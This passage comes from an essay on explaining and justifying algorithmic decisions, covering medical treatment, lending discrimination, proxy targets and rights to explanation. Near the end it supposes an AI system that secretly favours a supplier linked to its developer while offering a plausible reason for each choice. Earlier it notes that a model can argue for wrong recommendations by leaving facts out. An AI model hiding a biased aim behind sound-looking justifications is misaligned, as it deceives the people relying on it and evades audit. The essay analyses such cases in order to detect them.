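One of their cases is Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Dave comes from a culture centred on food, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy meals with his community. His doctor, Susan, has overlooked this and leans towards chemotherapy. Partly because of Dave's ethnicity, an AI system recommends palliative care, which would aim to keep him comfortable. If Dave learned only that his ethnicity had counted, he might reject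 good advice. If the second model gives a justification based on how chemotherapy would affect his meals, Susan can see what she missed.

The justification seems to be enough here, for much the same reason as with the proof. The right choice depends on what Dave cares about, and he can check that part of the argument himself. He still has to trust Susan about the side effects, but she can check those. It doesn't matter that the first model used his ethnicity as a proxy, as long as somebody makes sure the advice suits Dave and not just the average member of his group.

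### Whether a fluent system could justify anything

A model that can generate arguments for any recommendation will also generate them for the wrong ones. Its justification to Dave could have accurately described the extra years and the chance of remission without mentioning food.

Defenders of these systems reply that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a mistake in its facts or its reasoning. They think people are better at spotting mistakes in other people's arguments than at constructing sound ones, which is why journals use peer review. They also want the first model to be reliable, so that bad arguments are rare.

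How much a justification helps depends on how well the reader can tell sound arguments from faulty ones. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right and supported by sound arguments, and 20 wrong and supported by faulty ones. A doctor who accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments and half of the faulty ones will follow 72 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, so about 88 per cent of those she follows will be right. If she accepts faulty arguments as often as sound ones, she will follow 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, and 80 per cent will be right, the same share as if she had accepted everything.

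The reply is weakest when the mistake is an omission. A doctor who knows the subject can notice a false statement in an argument, but she can notice a missing fact only if she already knows it from another source. In close cases, such as the one that divided the judges in the war crimes experiment, there may be no mistake to find.

The same defenders discuss a harder case, in which Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, applies for a loan and the bank's system rejects him on the grounds that his score is below 720. White applicants in a similar position need only 660. A sensible bank might choose either threshold, depending on how much risk it wanted to take, so neither Sam's letter nor a white applicant's would look flawed on its own. The defenders agree that this is unfair. They propose auditing the justifications for consistency, without looking inside the model.

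That proposal would work, but it is a way of investigating causes. An auditor who compares Sam with white applicants who have the same score and income is changing his race and holding the rest fixed, as nearly as real cases allow. The auditor is testing whether race made a difference, without inspecting the model's inner workings. Sam can't run that test himself, because he has only his own letter.

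### When the calculation is open but the goal is wrong

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that helped to allocate healthcare resources in the United States. It was supposed to direct help to the patients with the greatest medical need, but it used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. But Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, so their care cost less, and the algorithm underestimated how much help they needed.

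Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One is white, and her care will cost $10,000 next year. The other is Black, and hers will cost $8,000 because she sees doctors less often. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, it will take only the first patient, even though both predictions are correct.

A full record of the calculation would show how the algorithm arrived at $8,000, and an auditor could replay it without finding an error. She still wouldn't know whether cost was the right thing to predict. One could defend predicting cost by arguing that a hospital should help the patients who will benefit most, and that people who use less care will benefit less. That seems doubtful, since extra help might be what gets them to a doctor. But the argument is about the programme's purpose, and nobody could settle it by studying the code.

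Still, somebody had to know that the algorithm predicted cost before anyone could ask whether it should. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose publishing this kind of information. They want the people responsible for an algorithm to disclose four things:

- what goals it serves and what limits it should respect
- how the developers turned those goals into something measurable
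- how well it performs, and on what test data
- proof that the same algorithm is applied to everybody

The healthcare algorithm went wrong at the second of these, when its developers used cost to measure need. The public could have challenged that choice without understanding the rest of the model.

Loi and colleagues give the example of a football stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. If 50,000 fans and one terrorist come to a match, a system that let everyone in would make only one mistake. Most people would reject that way of counting mistakes, but they could do so only if the vendor told them about it.

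They argue that design publicity can also justify individual decisions, including mistaken ones. Any lender will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid. If the goals of a bank's algorithm are good, its performance is acceptable and the bank applies it consistently, they consider each refusal procedurally just, much as the philosopher John Rawls thought that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions. In their example, a hospital allocates scarce treatment by lottery. If the person running the lottery recognises the head physician's son and gives him the treatment, the lottery no longer justifies anybody's result.

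This is a good defence of mistakes that nobody could have avoided with reasonable effort, but it is much less convincing when the bank has counted a credit card debt that the applicant has already paid off. Someone can correct her file, so she doesn't need to hear about the bank's overall error rate.

Loi and colleagues are right, however, that explanations of single decisions can miss discrimination. If a model uses postcode as a proxy for race, race won't appear in any applicant's explanation, but the effect will show in the figures for all applicants. An explanation can also make a model look worse than it is. It might reveal that an applicant of another race would have got the loan, even though the developers included race to even out the error rates between groups.

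### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because these critics overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

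The evidence from shoppers choosing stockings supports the first premise, but the evidence from people choosing homes counts against it. People seem to be more transparent about some kinds of influence than others, as language models are.

Giving a reason can also change what a person does later, which is not true of most machines. A loan officer who says she refused someone for lack of savings will face awkward questions if she approves a similar applicant the next day, so she has some incentive to stick to what she said. Some philosophers reject the double-standard argument on these grounds, and they can point to follow-ups of the choice-blindness experiments. People who had explained why they preferred a face they had in fact rejected tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. In a political version, people accepted an answer of theirs that experimenters had reversed, and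 their views were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the reversed answer.

A language model that gives a reason in one conversation doesn't carry it over to the next unless somebody stores it or trains the model on it. But this difference from a person seems to come from how the model is used, and a bank could remove it. The bank could write its stated rule into the software and follow it more strictly than any loan officer could. Committing to a stated reason also helps only with future decisions. People who defended a face they hadn't chosen became more predictable, but they were still wrong about their first choice.

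The second premise is weaker. Even if people and machines were equally opaque, there would be good reasons to ask more of machines. If a technical fault causes a bad decision, an account of the machine's apparent reasons won't help an engineer find the fault. People also have a right to keep some of their thinking private, and a scoring model presumably has no such right. An auditor can rerun a model on the same file, but can't get a fresh decision from a loan officer who remembers it. And a model's bias affects everyone who applies, not just the people who come to one prejudiced officer's desk.

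The sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) rejects the double standard for a different reason. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, she treats an explanation as communication. People explain themselves by reformulating what they have said or done until the listener understands enough to respond or object, without revealing what their neurons are doing or even all their thoughts. She would ask the same of machines, and she accepts that their explanations may differ from their actual processes.

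This describes conversations well, but someone who understands a justification well enough to object to it may still not know what actually decided the outcome. The loan applicant could have disputed what the bank's letter said about her debts, won that argument, and still not got the loan.

Zerilli sets a stricter condition in *Explaining machine learning decisions*. He notes that people naturally explain a chess computer by saying that it wants to win and knows the rules. He argues that this kind of explanation is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided that it also tracks the system's behaviour. It matters a great deal how wide a range of cases the explanation has to cover. The invented letter gave debts as the reason for refusals that were based on postcodes. That reason predicted most of the bank's decisions, but it misled the people who relied on it most,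 those who paid off their debts and applied again.

### What a refused person is owed

Robbins objects to the principle that AI should always be able to explain itself. He thinks the need for an explanation comes from the decision, not from whoever or whatever makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why.

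By this standard, many uses of AI need no explanation. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. If it misses one, he argues, the patient is no worse off than without it. This may not hold if operators come to depend on the software and stop listening for the signs themselves, a concern Robbins acknowledges. But researchers could measure whether this happens without knowing how the software recognises cardiac arrest.

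Robbins agrees that a refused loan requires an explanation, and he concludes that banks shouldn't use opaque machine learning to make loan decisions. He adds that explainable models would be pointless there, because someone has to judge whether a model's reasons are acceptable. If that person already knows which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

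Babic and colleagues answer that people can know which factors are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to admit students only on their college grades and entrance exam scores, and use a model to find the combination that best picks out talented students. Similarly, a bank might know that income and debts are relevant and postcodes are not, but still need data to work out how many points to deduct for a debt ratio of 45 per cent. It could then use an explanation to check that the model was not relying on unacceptable factors.

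Robbins also doubts that an explanation helps the person refused very much. An applicant who learns that her debt ratio counted against her can't tell whether it was high enough to justify the refusal, so Robbins would direct explanations mainly at the people who use the system. But the applicant might know something they don't, such as that the figure is wrong.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases a moral right to explanation on people's interest in standing up for themselves within institutions that have power over them. To do that, they need to know what the rules are, why the institution has them, and how it applied them. A loan applicant who knows only how the bank scored her can correct a mistake, but she can't argue that postcodes shouldn't count. If the bank only justifies its lending rules, she can dispute them but can't tell whether it followed them.

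Babic and colleagues would require justifications for sensitive decisions and those that share out scarce resources, but not for every automated stock trade. For decisions in between, people could request a justification. The researchers think having to state a reason exposes the powerful to scrutiny and shows respect to people who are turned down. Both benefits shrink if the stated reason had nothing to do with the decision. A patient who learned that his hospital had made up a respectable reason for refusing him treatment would probably feel less respected than if it had given no reason.

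### When the cause matters anyway

Discrimination is the clearest case. As with the jurors, a bank that refuses someone a loan because of her race has wronged her, even if another lender would have refused her because of her debts.

The causes of a decision also matter to anyone who will rely on the same decision-maker again. Robbins imagines making a chess move because it leaves the board looking balanced. It might happen to be the best move available, but nobody should take his advice on the next one. He says much the same about an algorithm that labels someone a dangerous criminal because of his race. The man may be dangerous, but the algorithm will also label others who aren't.

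One of Babic and colleagues' own examples shows why fixing a problem depends on knowing its cause. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, then finds that Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The white patients may be sicker, in which case the policy may be working as intended. Or the hospital's tests may be worse at detecting illness in Black patients. The stated policy is equally reasonable either way, but in the second case the hospital needs better tests.

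Babic and colleagues say that if an algorithmic decision is unjustified, the people responsible for it are blameworthy. But a wrongly refused loan might be the fault of a clerk who mistyped an income, a developer who included postcodes, or a loan officer who confirmed the result after twelve seconds. We can show that the refusal was wrong without knowing which of them to blame.

A hidden aim is the hardest to detect because every decision that serves it can be defensible. Suppose a company uses an AI system to choose suppliers. In 100 cases, the best two offers are about equally good, and one comes from a supplier connected with the system's developer. The system picks that supplier 90 times. It can justify each choice by a slightly lower price or faster delivery, and each justification may be sound. The bias is visible only across many choices, and an auditor could confirm it by swapping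 the names on the offers to see whether the system's choices change. The corrupt Chancellor's tax on sugary drinks raises the same problem. The tax was a good idea, but people would still want to know about her husband's company before they trusted her next budget.

### Which answer is enough

A justification is enough by itself when people agree on the standard, someone can check everything that bears on the decision (including whether anything is missing), and a bad cause wouldn't make the result wrong. The proof easily meets all three conditions. Dave's treatment comes close if he and Susan together know enough to notice what an argument has left out.

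A good track record is enough when mistakes do little harm and somebody can count them. Mistakes should be counted separately for each group. Robbins gives the example of software that detects cancerous moles better than dermatologists but performs poorly on dark skin. No explanation of a single diagnosis would reveal that weakness.

People need a causal explanation when the complaint is about the cause, or when they have to decide what to do next. An accurate list of the factors that changed the result is usually enough, and it doesn't have to cover every step inside the model. If they can't take the decision-maker's word that the list is accurate, they also need a record, or at least someone independent who can rerun the decision.

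Many decisions need both a justification and an account of how they were made. The loan applicant needs to know that her postcode lowered her score by 40 points, and the bank owes her an argument for why it should have. If the argument is good, she may have to accept the refusal, but she can't judge it while the bank is still telling her that she was refused because of her debts.
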